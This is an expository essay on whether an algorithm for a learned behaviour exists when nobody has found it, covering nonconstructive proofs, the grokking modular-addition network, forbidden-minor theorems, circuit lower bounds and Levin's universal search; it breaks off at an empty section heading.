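# Does an algorithm exist for a learned behaviour when nobody has found it? Existence and discovery in machine learning

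## What it can mean to say that an algorithm exists

An algorithm is a set of instructions for computing an output from an input in elementary steps. For most of the history of computing, people devised the algorithms and machines carried them out. In machine learning, a programmer instead writes a training procedure that adjusts a large collection of numbers until they give good outputs on examples. The resulting model can often do things that no one knows how to program by hand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give superhuman play at Go and poker, and protein folding, as examples.

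Someone who says that an algorithm for folding proteins must exist, even though nobody has written one, could be making any of several claims. Some of these are much stronger than others, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another. Researchers have faced the same difficulty for decades in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies the resources computations need. They often prove that an object or algorithm exists long before anyone can produce it.

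### Functions, programs and networks

A mathematical function pairs every permitted input with one output. It specifies what the answer should be but not how to get it. A program is a way of getting it, written in a language precise enough for a machine. Barak (2023) treats this as the difference between specification and implementation in the textbook chapter *Defining computation*, and warns that people often confuse the two. Under Barak's definition, an algorithm computes a function if following its instructions yields the right output for every input. Many different programs can compute the same function.

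Addition modulo 113, for example, takes two whole numbers between 0 and 112, adds them, and subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 57 and 90 give 34. Clock arithmetic does the same with 12. One program for this function stores the answers for all 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs in a table and looks up the right one. Another is a single line of code, `(a + b) % 113`, where `%` gives the remainder after division.

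Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, obtained a third program by training a neural network. A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own adjustable numbers (the weights), adds up the results, and applies a simple fixed operation, such as replacing negative values with zero. Training sets the weights, usually by gradient descent. This method starts from random weights, then repeatedly measures the error on some examples, works out for each weight which direction of change would reduce the error, and moves every weight a little that way.

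Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830 of them, for 40,000 passes. For thousands of passes the network answered the training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. This performance is a learned behaviour, which means an input-output pattern that a model acquires by training, without anyone writing rules for it. The layer sizes in the paper imply about 227,000 weights, or almost eighteen for every entry in the table, so the learned program is by far the largest of the three.

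### Size and speed

All three programs are quick because 113 is small, but the differences between them grow with the modulus. If the modulus has n binary digits, adding digit by digit takes a number of steps roughly proportional to n, while the table has up to 2²ⁿ entries. For a modulus of 100 binary digits, the sum takes a few hundred steps, while the table would need more than 10⁵⁹ entries.

The digit-by-digit method runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, such as n or n³. The table grows exponentially. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares gaps of this kind to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. The distinction is only a rough guide to practical speed. Aaronson grants that an exponential algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ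 steps would be much faster in practice than a polynomial one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps. Such cases have been rare enough that complexity theorists use polynomial time as their standard of efficiency.

P is the class of problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a polynomial-time algorithm can check, even if the solutions are hard to find. A completed Sudoku, for example, is easy to check. Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether every problem in NP is also in P is an open question, known as the P versus NP problem.

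### Four claims

"An algorithm for this behaviour exists" can mean at least four things. The weakest is the *bare existence claim*, that some program computes the behaviour, whatever its size or speed. This is always true if the behaviour has finitely many possible inputs, because a program can look up each output in a table. The *efficiency claim* is that some program computes the behaviour within a stated size or running time. The *readability claim* is that some program that computes the behaviour is short and clear enough for a person to follow. The *implementation claim* is that the trained model carries out a particular program.

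The claim that an algorithm exists can be true even when no efficient algorithm exists. For example, exhaustive search can in principle determine whether White can force a win from a given position in chess on an n × n board. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* places this problem in the class EXP, for exponential time, and no polynomial-time algorithm for it can exist.

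Counting shows that such cases are normal. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates that computes a function of bits. Every function from n bits to one bit has a circuit. One can build it by making one circuit for the case where the first bit is 1 and another for the case where it is 0, adding a few gates to select between them, and building each of the two circuits the same way. The size roughly doubles with every input bit, which gives about 2 × 2ⁿ gates. The chapter *Code as data, data as code* (Barak, 2023) shows that one often cannot do much better. There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ such functions, and a circuit with s gates fits into a string of about s × log s bits, up to a constant factor, so there are far fewer small circuits than functions. Most functions need a number of gates that grows like 2ⁿ/n. Addition and the other functions people usually care about are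 exceptions.

An efficient program need not be readable. Suppose someone fills the 12,769 places of the addition table with random numbers between 0 and 112. Looking up an entry takes no longer than before. But there are 113 to the power 12,769 such tables, roughly 2 to the power 87,000, and fewer than 2ᵏ programs shorter than k bits. Almost all of these tables therefore have no program much shorter than 87,000 bits, or about eleven thousand characters. A person could read a program of that length, but would in effect be reading the table again in another notation. Networks can learn behaviour of this sort. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that models trained on randomised data may memorise it and never generalise.

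A readable program also need not be the one the model uses. The one-line formula for addition modulo 113 is easy to read and gives the same answers as the network. According to Nanda and colleagues' analysis, though, the network instead turns the two numbers into angles and combines them with sines and cosines. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the formula is behaviourally faithful, because it produces the model's outputs, but not explanatorily faithful, which would also require its intermediate steps to match the model's.

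### The argument from a working model

People who infer from a model's success that an algorithm exists argue that the trained model does the task and the model is a program, so a program that does the task exists.

It is hard to deny that the model is a program. The weights are a finite list of numbers, and a programmer wrote the rule for using them. Barak's *Defining computation* includes an exercise in showing that networks built from common components can simulate circuits of NAND gates (an AND followed by a NOT), and adds that these circuits can also simulate networks, so the two are equivalent as models of computation. The standard definition of an algorithm requires only instructions and elementary steps. One could reasonably reserve the word for something that embodies a method, and so exclude a quarter of a million unexplained numbers, but that builds the readability claim into the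 definition. Chatbots usually pick each word partly at random. The network computes only the probabilities and a few lines of ordinary code make the draw, but the two together are still a program.

The premise that the model does the task needs more care, because the task can be defined in two ways. If the task is to produce whatever this model produces, the premise is true by definition, and the conclusion is that some program behaves like this model, mistakes included. If the task is defined independently of the model, as correct addition or accurate translation is, the premise is an empirical claim. That claim is demanding, because a single wrong answer means that the model computes some other function.

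For addition modulo 113, the evidence is complete. Nanda and colleagues tested the network on every pair they had left out of training. The test loss, which measures error on those pairs, rules out even the few mistakes that "nearly 100%" accuracy would allow. The usual loss for such a task is the average, over all pairs, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. If the network prefers a wrong answer for a pair, it gives the right one a probability of at most one half, so that pair adds at least 0.69 to the sum. One such pair among roughly 8,900 would push the average above 0.00007, but the test loss in the paper is 0.00000024. The network therefore gets every test pair right. It had already reached 100% on the training pairs, so it computes the function in Barak's strict sense.

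Nobody can do this for translation, because a model that accepts even a page of text has more possible inputs than anyone could enumerate, and testers try a minute fraction of them. In such a case, the argument shows only that there is a program that gave good answers on the inputs tested. Any claim that it gives good answers on other inputs rests on induction, and calling the model an algorithm does not strengthen that induction.

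Granted its premises, the argument proves the bare existence claim. For a model that runs fast it also proves an efficiency claim, because the size and running time are there to measure: for the addition network, 227,000 weights and a few hundred thousand multiplications per answer. This efficiency claim covers only the inputs that the model accepts. A network with fixed layers resembles a Boolean circuit in handling inputs of limited length, so a good network for 113 is no proof that a polynomial-time algorithm exists for moduli of every length. (One does exist, but we know that from school.)

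The argument cannot prove the readability claim. A network that had memorised the scrambled table would also satisfy both premises, and almost certainly no readable program for that table exists. Anyone who thinks that a readable algorithm underlies some learned behaviour needs further evidence. The obvious candidate is success on inputs outside the training set, which memorising would not explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely on such success, arguing that a model generalises to the extent that it captures regularities in its data, and that regularities make a shorter description possible. This seems right, but a description can be vastly shorter than a table of all possible inputs and still run to billions of numbers, as the largest models now do.

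### The explanation that is always available

Every model trivially implements at least one program, which is the model itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the corresponding explanation the straightforward explanation. It lists every step of the computation by which a network f maps an input x to an output y. This trace is a formal proof that f(x) = y, but they note that it is typically neither concise nor illuminating.

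For the inputs 57 and 90, the trace would list several hundred thousand multiplications and additions and end in 113 scores, with the highest for 34. The trace proves that the network outputs 34, but checking that 34 is the correct sum is a separate step. It also doesn't show what the network outputs for 58 and 90. Producing all 12,769 traces and comparing each result with the formula would completely prove that the network adds correctly, but a reader could work through that proof and still not understand how the network does it.

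Every model has such traces, so saying that an explanation of its behaviour exists does not distinguish it from any other model. A more informative claim has to restrict what counts as an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that an explanation a person can understand should be fairly short, with a length that grows more slowly than the number of weights and does not depend on the number of inputs. They conjecture that explanations people can understand exist for everything important in the behaviour of a broad class of intelligent systems, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They do not argue that it is true, but they remark that arguments for it would probably look like existence proofs and that finding the explanations might take a lot of computation. The conjecture could therefore be true even if researchers never find the explanations.

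In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for analysing a system: what it computes and why, the representation and procedure it uses, and the physical realisation of that procedure. The formula for addition modulo 113 states what is computed. The trace belongs to the level of realisation, which for a network means matrix multiplications and the chips that perform them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that researchers formally know essentially everything about this level. They lack knowledge of the procedure the network uses. Marr's terms are confusing here, because an interesting implementation claim about a trained model usually concerns his algorithmic level, not the one he named "implementation".

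### Known to exist, discoverable, found, understood

The four claims are about which programs exist, whether or not anyone knows of them or has them written down. People can know that a program exists without having it. A program is *discoverable* if a stated search method would find it with resources that someone could have. People have *found* it once they have it written down, and *understood* it once they can follow how it works.

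Something can exist even if a given search cannot reach it. In 1956 Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about the problem of deciding whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. As Aaronson recounts, a computer can settle this by trying every string of that length. People have found and fully understand this search algorithm, but with n = 1,000 there are some 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings to try, and the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation before the search ends. A proof may therefore exist that this method cannot discover, though another method might. Gödel saw that a far quicker method was conceivable, and his question of whether one exists was an early form of P versus NP. Algorithms can be in a similar position. The graph minor theorem guarantees that algorithms exist for certain problems about networks of points and lines, but it does not supply them.

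A program can be discoverable before anyone has looked for it. Nanda and colleagues trained a network to do addition modulo 113 and got similar results with other primes, so the same training would very likely yield a network for some prime they did not try. Nobody has that network until somebody runs the training. When training for 113 ended, Nanda and colleagues had found a program for addition modulo 113 that they did not yet understand. Working out its procedure from the weights took what they describe as significant manual effort.

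These states don't have to occur in order. In machine learning, people mostly learn that a network of a certain size can do a task by training one that does it, so finding such a network is also how they prove that one exists.

### Existence without a construction

Mathematicians often prove that something exists before they find it. Such a proof may be *nonconstructive*, meaning that it shows the thing exists without identifying it or giving a way to find it. The standard example is a proof that there are irrational numbers a and b (numbers that can't be written as a fraction of whole numbers) for which a to the power b is rational. Let c be √2 to the power √2. If c is rational, take a = b = √2. If c is irrational, take a = c and b = √2. Then a to the power b is √2 to the power (√2 × √2), which is √2 squared, or 2. One of the two pairs must work, but the proof doesn't show which.

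Some mathematicians do not accept this as a proof of existence. In constructive mathematics, "there exists" means strictly "we can construct" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Constructive Mathematics*, 1997). L. E. J. Brouwer, who founded the branch called intuitionism, held that a mathematical object exists if and only if someone can construct it mentally. Hermann Weyl complained that nonconstructive proofs "inform the world that a treasure exists without disclosing its location".

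The dispute hardly affects the argument from a working model, because a trained network is a construction. It matters for theorems about algorithms that nobody has. For those, the classical meaning is more useful, on which it is enough to show that non-existence would lead to a contradiction. Most mathematicians use this meaning, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in Mathematics* acknowledges that classical mathematics remains the widely practised kind. More importantly, a constructivist cannot say that an algorithm exists but that nobody has any way to produce it, and so cannot describe the gap between existence and discovery.

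A constructive proof may still leave its object undiscoverable in practice, since a search through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings counts as a construction. Markov's principle, a disputed principle from the Russian school of constructivism named after A. A. Markov, even allows searches with no bound. It applies to infinite sequences of zeros and ones. If assuming that every term is zero leads to a contradiction, then the sequence contains a one, and checking the terms in turn will find it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this search is not guaranteed to finish before the end of the universe, and reports that most constructive mathematicians regard the principle with suspicion or outright disbelief.

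## Proofs that an algorithm exists that do not say what it is

Anyone with a trained network's weights has a program they can run. Complexity theorists also have proofs that a program exists that do not provide the program. In *Nonconstructive Tools for Proving Polynomial-Time Decidability*, Fellows and Langston (1988) described such proofs as a sharp break with the custom of showing that a problem is in P, which had generally meant producing an efficient algorithm for it. Their tools guaranteed only that an algorithm existed, and they used them to show that a number of problems whose complexity had not otherwise been settled were in P.

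Some of these proofs give the whole program except for a short list. With others, a person could have the right program and be unable to tell that it is right.

### Finitely many possible answers

There is a one-line program that correctly answers whether P equals NP. Since P either equals NP or doesn't, one of two programs must be correct: the one that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no". This argument proves that a correct program exists but doesn't show which of the two it is.

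The Computational Complexity blog post *Graph Minor Theorem and Non Const Algorithms* (2008) gives a version that takes an input. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. Let f(k) be 1 if some algorithm solves SAT in about nᵏ steps, and 0 otherwise. An algorithm fast enough for one k is fast enough for every larger k, so f is either 0 everywhere or 0 up to some threshold and 1 from there on. Each of these candidates is easy to program, so f is in P, but nobody knows which program computes it. The post calls the example cheap, and this is fair because f only restates an open problem as a function.

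Richman (2000), in *nonconstructive existence proofs of algorithms*, applies the same reasoning to the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. No algorithm solves it for all programs, but there are only finitely many programs of length at most n, so for each n a finite table has all the right answers. Richman observes that nobody will ever have all of these tables explicitly, because a rule for producing the table for every n would solve the halting problem. Someone could still work out the table for a particular small n.

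Each table could be filled in from a single number, the count of programs of at most n bits that eventually halt. A person who knew this number could run all the programs side by side, wait until that many had stopped, and conclude that the others never would. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of at most n bits, so the number fits into n + 1 binary digits. For n = 1,000, a string of 1,001 digits would be enough to fill in the whole table, but no general method can confirm that a proposed string is the right one.

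### Sylver Coinage

A less artificial case comes from Sylver Coinage, a game that the mathematician John Conway invented. Two players take turns naming positive whole numbers. Neither may name a number that is a sum of numbers already named, with repeats allowed, and whoever names 1 loses. After 5 and 4, for example, only 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 11 are left. The problem is to determine which opening moves win if both sides then play perfectly.

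R. L. Hutchings proved that every prime from 5 upwards is a winning opening move, so every other number with such a prime factor is a losing one. If the first player opens with 35, the second can reply with 5. Since 35 is a multiple of 5, it no longer affects the game, and the second player is in the position of someone who opened with 5.

This leaves the numbers of the form 2ⁱ × 3ʲ. The same reply shows that no winning opening can divide another. If 2ⁱ × 3ʲ wins, any other winner of this form must therefore have a smaller power of 2 and a larger power of 3, or the reverse. No two winners can have the same power of 2 or of 3, so at most i winners have a smaller power of 2 and at most j have a smaller power of 3. Only finitely many numbers of this form can therefore win. Sicherman's *Guy's Twenty Questions in Sylver Coinage* states the full result that the winning openings are the primes above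 3 and at most finitely many numbers 2ᵐ × 3ⁿ.

An algorithm for recognising winning openings therefore exists, and in 1982 Elwyn Berlekamp, Conway and Richard Guy printed it as a flow chart in their book *Winning Ways for Your Mathematical Plays*. A number wins if it is a prime above 3 or is on a certain finite list, and otherwise it loses. Nobody knows what is on the list. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and 12 are not, and the first undecided case is 16, for which Conway offered a prize of $1,000 in 2017. Sicherman's index of results, *Sylver Coinage*, includes a 2026 analysis of positions that follow from 6 and 16, but no solution for 16 alone. The list may well be empty, in which case a program that only checks whether a number is a prime above 3 is already correct.

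The proof also gives no bound on the length of the list. The limit of i + j further winners applies only once somebody has found a first one. A computer cannot play out the game from 16 either, because the second player has infinitely many possible replies.

Hutchings's theorem shows that the opener can win, but not how. After 5 and 4, the largest number left is 11, and naming any of the others would make 11 unavailable (naming 7, for instance, gives 4 + 7). If one of those other moves wins, the player to move can make it. If none does, the player can name 11. The opponent must then make one of those other moves, which leaves the same position as if 11 had not been named, because the move would have made 11 unavailable anyway. Since none of those moves wins, the player who named 11 can win.

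Here there are six moves to check, and 11 is a winning move. In larger games such checking may be infeasible. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (2019) shows that finding a winning move can be hard in general, even where an argument like this one guarantees that there is one. The result covers broad classes of games that include Hex and Chomp, but it does not settle how hard the problem is for either game.

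### Forbidden minors

The best-known proofs of this kind concern graphs, which are networks of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). A minor of a graph is any graph that one can get from it by deleting vertices or edges, or by contracting edges (shrinking an edge until its two ends merge). A ring of ten vertices has a triangle as a minor, because contracting seven of its edges leaves three.

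A family of graphs is minor-closed if every minor of a member is also a member. The planar graphs, which one can draw on a flat page without edges crossing, are an example, because deleting or shrinking an edge in such a drawing never creates a crossing.

Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved that every infinite collection of graphs includes two of which one is a minor of the other. Mohar (2006) recounts in *a Graph Minor* that the proof belongs to a series of twenty long papers that took twenty-one years to publish. The consequence for algorithms follows by the Sylver Coinage argument, with minors in place of divisors. The forbidden minors of a minor-closed family are the graphs outside it whose own smaller minors are all inside. None of them is a minor of another, so by the theorem there are finitely many. Every graph outside the family contains at least one, because the graph can be shrunk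 until no further step is possible without entering the family. A graph therefore belongs to the family exactly when it contains none of the forbidden minors.

A graph belongs to a minor-closed family if it contains none of the graphs on the family's finite list of forbidden minors. Robertson and Seymour found a method that decides in about n³ steps whether a fixed graph H is a minor of a graph with n vertices. Ken-ichi Kawarabayashi, Yusuke Kobayashi and Bruce Reed reduced this to n² in 2012. Korhonen, Pilipczuk and Stamoulis (2024), in *Minor Containment and Disjoint Paths in almost-linear time*, reduced it further to n¹⁺ᵒ⁽¹⁾, where the exponent approaches 1 as the graph grows. Each family's list is fixed, so testing for every graph on it still takes almost-linear time, and every minor-closed family therefore has an almost-linear membership test.

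This efficiency claim covers infinitely many problems, and to apply it one only has to show that a family is minor-closed. A later post on the blog Computational Complexity compares this to proving in calculus that a complicated function has a maximum between 0 and 1. It is enough to show that the function is continuous and cite Weierstrass's theorem, without locating the maximum.

Mohar points out that the proof gives neither a procedure for finding the forbidden minors nor a bound on how many there are. How much this matters depends on the family. For planar graphs, mathematicians knew the list long before the theorem. It contains two graphs: one with five vertices all joined to one another, and one with two groups of three vertices, where each vertex is joined to every vertex in the other group.

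A linkless embedding places a graph in three-dimensional space so that no two of its loops are linked like the rings of a chain. There are infinitely many ways to place a graph in space, so it was not obvious that any algorithm, however slow, could decide whether a graph has such an embedding. The theorem implied that a polynomial-time algorithm existed, although the full list of forbidden minors had not yet been established. Mathematicians later completed the program by proving that there are exactly seven, all obtainable from a ten-vertex graph called the Petersen graph by exchanging triangles and three-pointed stars.

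A knotless embedding is a placement of a graph in which no loop forms a knot. The same theorem applies, and the same program would work with a complete list of forbidden minors, but when Mohar wrote in 2006 people knew only scattered examples, including the graph of seven vertices all joined to one another. With a partial list, the program is right whenever it rejects a graph, but a graph it accepts may contain a forbidden minor that nobody has found.

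The running time of the test for a single minor H includes a factor that depends on H. Korhonen and colleagues can show how to compute that factor only by relying on a newer proof of one of Robertson and Seymour's structural results, because the original proof did not directly give computable values for its constants. With the original proof alone, we would know that each H has its own almost-linear algorithm, but we would not have a single program that handles every H.

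### From an incomplete list to a working program

Writing out an algorithm may not require the complete list of forbidden minors. Computer searches have found several thousand for graphs that can be drawn without crossings on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, and Mohar saw no indication of how to finish the list. Yet researchers have used other methods to write out full algorithms that test in linear time whether a graph can be drawn without crossings on a given surface.

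According to Computational Complexity, Fellows and Langston later found a more general method for converting most of these existence proofs into actual polynomial-time algorithms. The conversion adds at most one power of n to the running time and makes the constant factor even worse.

Vertex cover shows how such a conversion can work. The problem is to decide, for a fixed k, whether some set of k vertices touches every edge of a graph. The graphs that have such a set form a minor-closed family. For each value from k down to 0, the program keeps a list of the forbidden minors found so far, and each list starts empty.

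1. If the graph contains a minor on the list for k, the program answers no, which is certain to be right.
2. Otherwise it tries to build a cover. It looks for a vertex whose removal leaves a graph that passes the current test for k − 1, removes it, and continues in the same way. If the vertices it has removed touch every edge, it answers yes, which is also certain to be right.
3. If the attempt fails, one of the lists must be incomplete. The program takes the next graph in order of size, works out by brute force whether it belongs on any of the lists, adds it if so, and returns to the first step.

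The complete lists are finite, so the third step can happen only a fixed number of times, however large the input graph is. The program therefore runs in polynomial time and gives only correct answers, without ever having to establish that its lists are complete. The argument does not give the fixed number of repetitions, so the person running the program knows that it takes polynomial time but not how long it will take. The method also works only for families where a yes answer can be checked, as a proposed cover can.

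No general procedure can compute the list of forbidden minors from a description of the family, even if the description is a working membership test. Given any program Q, let a graph with v vertices belong to the family if Q has not halted within v steps. Membership can be tested by running Q for v steps. The family is minor-closed because a minor never has more vertices than the original graph. If Q never halts, every graph belongs and the list is empty. If Q halts after t steps, the list's only entry is the graph with t vertices and no edges. A procedure that turned membership tests into lists would therefore determine whether Q halts, and no procedure can do that for every Q. A bound on the list's length would not help, because the list for these families never has more than one entry.

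### Counting

Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that most functions from n bits to one bit have no small circuit, using the counting argument given in the first section. There are 2 to the power 1,048,576 such functions of 20 bits. Each gate in a 30,000-gate circuit performs one of 16 two-input operations and takes its two inputs from the circuit's inputs or other gates. That allows fewer than 2³⁴ choices per gate, and so fewer than 2 to the power 1,020,000 circuits. A 20-bit function whose table is filled in by coin tosses will therefore almost certainly need more than 30,000 gates.

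Nobody could feasibly prove that a particular function is hard by ruling out every small circuit one by one. Hard functions are common, but the proof that they exist gives no practical way to recognise one. In principle, a search could find the first hard function by going through the functions in order and trying every small circuit on each. That function is therefore precisely defined, but the search would need more resources than people could have.

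Complexity theorists want an explicit example instead, which usually means a function in P, or at least in NP, that provably needs large circuits. A lower bound of n − 1 gates is easy to prove if all n inputs can affect the output, because each two-input gate merges at most two signals into one. For better bounds, people have mostly used gate elimination. They fix an input bit to a value that makes several gates redundant, remove those gates, and repeat. If each of about n rounds removes at least three gates, the original circuit must have had at least about 3n gates.

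Progress by this route was slow. *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (Yianni and Allahyar, 2026) relates that Larry Stockmeyer and Wolfgang Paul obtained bounds of 2.5n and Norbert Blum obtained 3n, and that more than thirty years passed before anyone exceeded Blum's figure. *Circuit Depth Reductions* (2018) gives the record at the time as (3 + 1/86)n, leaving aside lower-order terms. Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang then reached 3.1n. That was still the record in April 2026, when *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) noted that nobody could name a function in NP that needs even 10n gates, and that one formal version of gate elimination cannot get past 5n. Later that year Om Swostik Mishra and Rahul Santhanam raised the record to 3.5n, as *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) reports, and then to almost 4n. For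 a function of 20 bits, 4n is 80 gates, but almost every such function needs more than 30,000.

In November 2026 an OpenAI model proved the first lower bound on the number of gates needed for an explicit function that grows faster than any multiple of n. The function, element distinctness, tests whether all the entries in a list are different. It is in P, since one can sort the list and compare neighbours. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* gives the bound as n(log n)ᵃ gates, for some positive constant a. The proof was part of a paper about matrix multiplication, and OpenAI had not drawn attention to it. According to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noticed it while reading the paper. The result ended a search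 that began in the early 1970s, but n(log n)ᵃ is still far smaller than Shannon's 2ⁿ/n.

Results are stronger in two neighbouring settings. The first is algebraic circuits, which add and multiply numbers instead of combining bits. On the same day in November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that an explicit polynomial, the permanent of an n × n matrix (the determinant's formula with every minus sign changed to a plus), needs algebraic circuits larger than any fixed power of n. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts the stronger of the two bounds at about e to the power (log n)⁴ᐟ³, up to a constant in the exponent. The best known circuits are much larger, with about 2ⁿ gates. The second setting relaxes the meaning of "explicit". *Symmetric Exponential Time Requires Near-Maximum Circuit Size* (Chen, Hirahara and Ren, 2024) proves a bound close to Shannon's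 figure for a function in a class that allows exponential time, far more than P allows.

### Fixing the random bits

Shannon's count shows that there are too few small circuits to compute every function. A similar count can show that there are fewer bad choices than choices in total, so at least one good choice exists. Mathematicians used this method to prove that good error-correcting codes and well-connected sparse graphs exist, and later constructed some. In 1978 Leonard Adleman applied the idea to algorithms that toss coins.

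The Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers never rejects a prime, and it wrongly accepts any given composite number with probability at most 1/4. A person who runs it 33 times with fresh coin tosses, and rejects the number if any run does, is wrong with probability at most 1/4³³, or 2⁻⁶⁶. That person could instead make all the coin tosses in advance and use the same string of results for every number. There are 2⁶⁴ numbers of up to 64 bits, and at most a fraction 2⁻⁶⁶ of the strings give the wrong answer for each. Even if no two numbers shared a bad string, at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻⁶⁶, or a quarter, of all strings would be bad. At least three quarters of the strings therefore give the right answer for every number of up to 64 bits. With any one of these strings written into the program, the test no longer needs coin tosses and never errs on numbers of that size.

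Adding up the bad cases like this is called the union bound. Adleman's theorem extends the argument to every problem that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm solves with an error probability of at most 1/3 on each input. Suppose we run the algorithm t times and take the majority answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that at least half the runs are wrong is at most e to the power −t/18. For inputs of n bits, 13n runs bring this below 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ inputs, so the strings of coin tosses that fail on some input make up less than the whole, and at least one string gives the right answer on every input. Its length is 13n times the number of coin tosses in a single run, which is polynomial in n.

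In this case the proof does bound the size of the program, and it supplies everything except the string. With 26n runs instead of 13n, fewer than one string in 2ⁿ is bad, so a string made by tossing coins is almost certain to be good. The obvious way to confirm that a string is good is to compare the program's answer with the correct one on all 2ⁿ inputs, which is infeasible for n = 1,000. A person can therefore obtain a program that is almost certainly right on every input of that length but have no practical way to be sure.

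Adleman's theorem also gives less than a polynomial-time algorithm in the usual sense. Each input length has its own string, and a single program cannot contain infinitely many of them, so the theorem gives a separate circuit of polynomial size for each length. A version of the halting problem shows how little that can imply. If we number all programs and represent the nth by a row of n ones, there is only one question to answer for each length, which is whether the nth program halts. A circuit that always outputs the right bit answers it. These circuits are about as small as a circuit can be, but no algorithm can produce the right one for every length.

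## Programs written down before anyone knew what they achieve

Those circuits exist for every length, but no algorithm can produce them. Conversely, people can have a complete program and not know how fast it is, even when they understand every line and can prove that no other program beats it by more than a constant factor.

### Running every program at once

Leonid Levin announced the first result of this kind in a 1973 paper. It concerns search problems, in which a fast program can check a proposed answer. Factoring 8,051 is one example, because anyone can confirm the factors by multiplying 83 by 97. Levin's theorem was that every search problem has an algorithm whose running time is the best possible, up to a constant factor and an added polynomial. Lipton (2011) remarks in *Levin's Great Discoveries* that the paper contains "not a single proof", and that Vladimir Sazonov eventually worked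 out a proof of this theorem. Levin recalls in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem...* that his mentor, Andrei Kolmogorov, found this notion of optimality too abstract but agreed to let the paper include it.

The algorithm runs all possible programs side by side and gives a program of L bits a share of about 2⁻ᴸ of the computing time. Since nobody can start infinitely many programs at once, a practical version works in phases, numbered i = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

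1. It lists every program of up to i bits.
2. It runs each program on the given input for 2ⁱ⁻ᴸ steps, where L is that program's length.
3. It checks anything a program outputs and stops at the first correct answer. If there is none, it starts the next phase.

In phase 10, a program of 10 bits gets one step, a program of 9 bits gets two, and a program of 3 bits gets 128. Most of these programs are nonsense and many would run forever, but the time limit stops them and the check rejects any wrong answers.

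Suppose that some program of L bits solves the problem in T steps, including the check. The search succeeds no later than the first phase i for which 2ⁱ⁻ᴸ is at least T, and in that phase 2ⁱ is less than 2 × 2ᴸ × T. In the usual encoding, no program is the beginning of another, so the shares 2⁻ᴸ of all programs add up to at most 1. Phase i therefore takes at most 2ⁱ steps, and all the phases up to and including it take less than twice that. The whole search takes fewer than 4 × 2ᴸ × T steps, compared with T for running the good program directly. The 4 comes from restarting the programs in every phase, and the bound for a truly parallel search is 2ᴸ × T.

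The factor 2ᴸ depends on the program but not on the input. If the best program takes n³ steps, the search takes some constant times n³, even if nobody has thought of that program.

Nobody knows of a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT that finds a satisfying assignment of true and false whenever a formula has one, and most complexity theorists doubt that such an algorithm exists. If it does, it has some length L, so Levin's search also finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for finding satisfying assignments therefore exists if and only if Levin's search, which is already known and short enough for a student to write in an afternoon, is fast on formulas that have one. The equivalence covers only finding solutions, because if a formula has no satisfying assignment, no output passes the check and the search never stops.

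This search is of no practical help to anyone who wants to solve a problem. For a program of 100 bits, 2ᴸ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If that program runs in a microsecond, the search could take 4 × 10¹⁶ years, about three million times the age of the universe. A length of 100 bits is only twelve or thirteen characters of text, while useful programs have thousands. "Polynomial time" ignores constant factors, so a program can run in polynomial time and still take too long for anyone to run it to the end.

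### How large the constant has to be

The factor depends heavily on the language in which the programs are written. The formula for addition modulo 113, `(a+b)%113`, has nine characters. At eight bits per character that makes 72 bits, and 2⁷² is about 5 × 10²¹. Someone who already knew the formula could easily design a language with only sixteen symbols (the ten digits, two letters, two operators and two brackets), which needs four bits for each. The formula would then take 36 bits, leaving aside a few to mark where it ends, and 2³⁶ is about 69 billion, which an ordinary computer can manage.

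Levin notes that every bit the language wastes doubles the search time, but he doubts that the constants must be enormous. He argues that human brains evolved for "jumping in trees", yet people prove Fermat's theorem, so they must have some efficient and fairly universal method of guessing. He also suspects that brains have a language that wastes few bits, though he admits this is just a feeling. The argument suggests that good general methods of discovery exist. It is weaker evidence about Levin's own search, because mathematicians start from years of training and other people's results, not from a list of all programs.

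Levin also poses the question formally, for a search problem to which every other search problem reduces, such as colouring the points of a graph with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. He asks whether the problem has an algorithm that no other algorithm can beat by a factor of ten on any infinite set of graphs. The theorem guarantees an algorithm that others can beat only by constant factors, but it leaves open whether those factors have to be large.

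### Replacing the check with a proof

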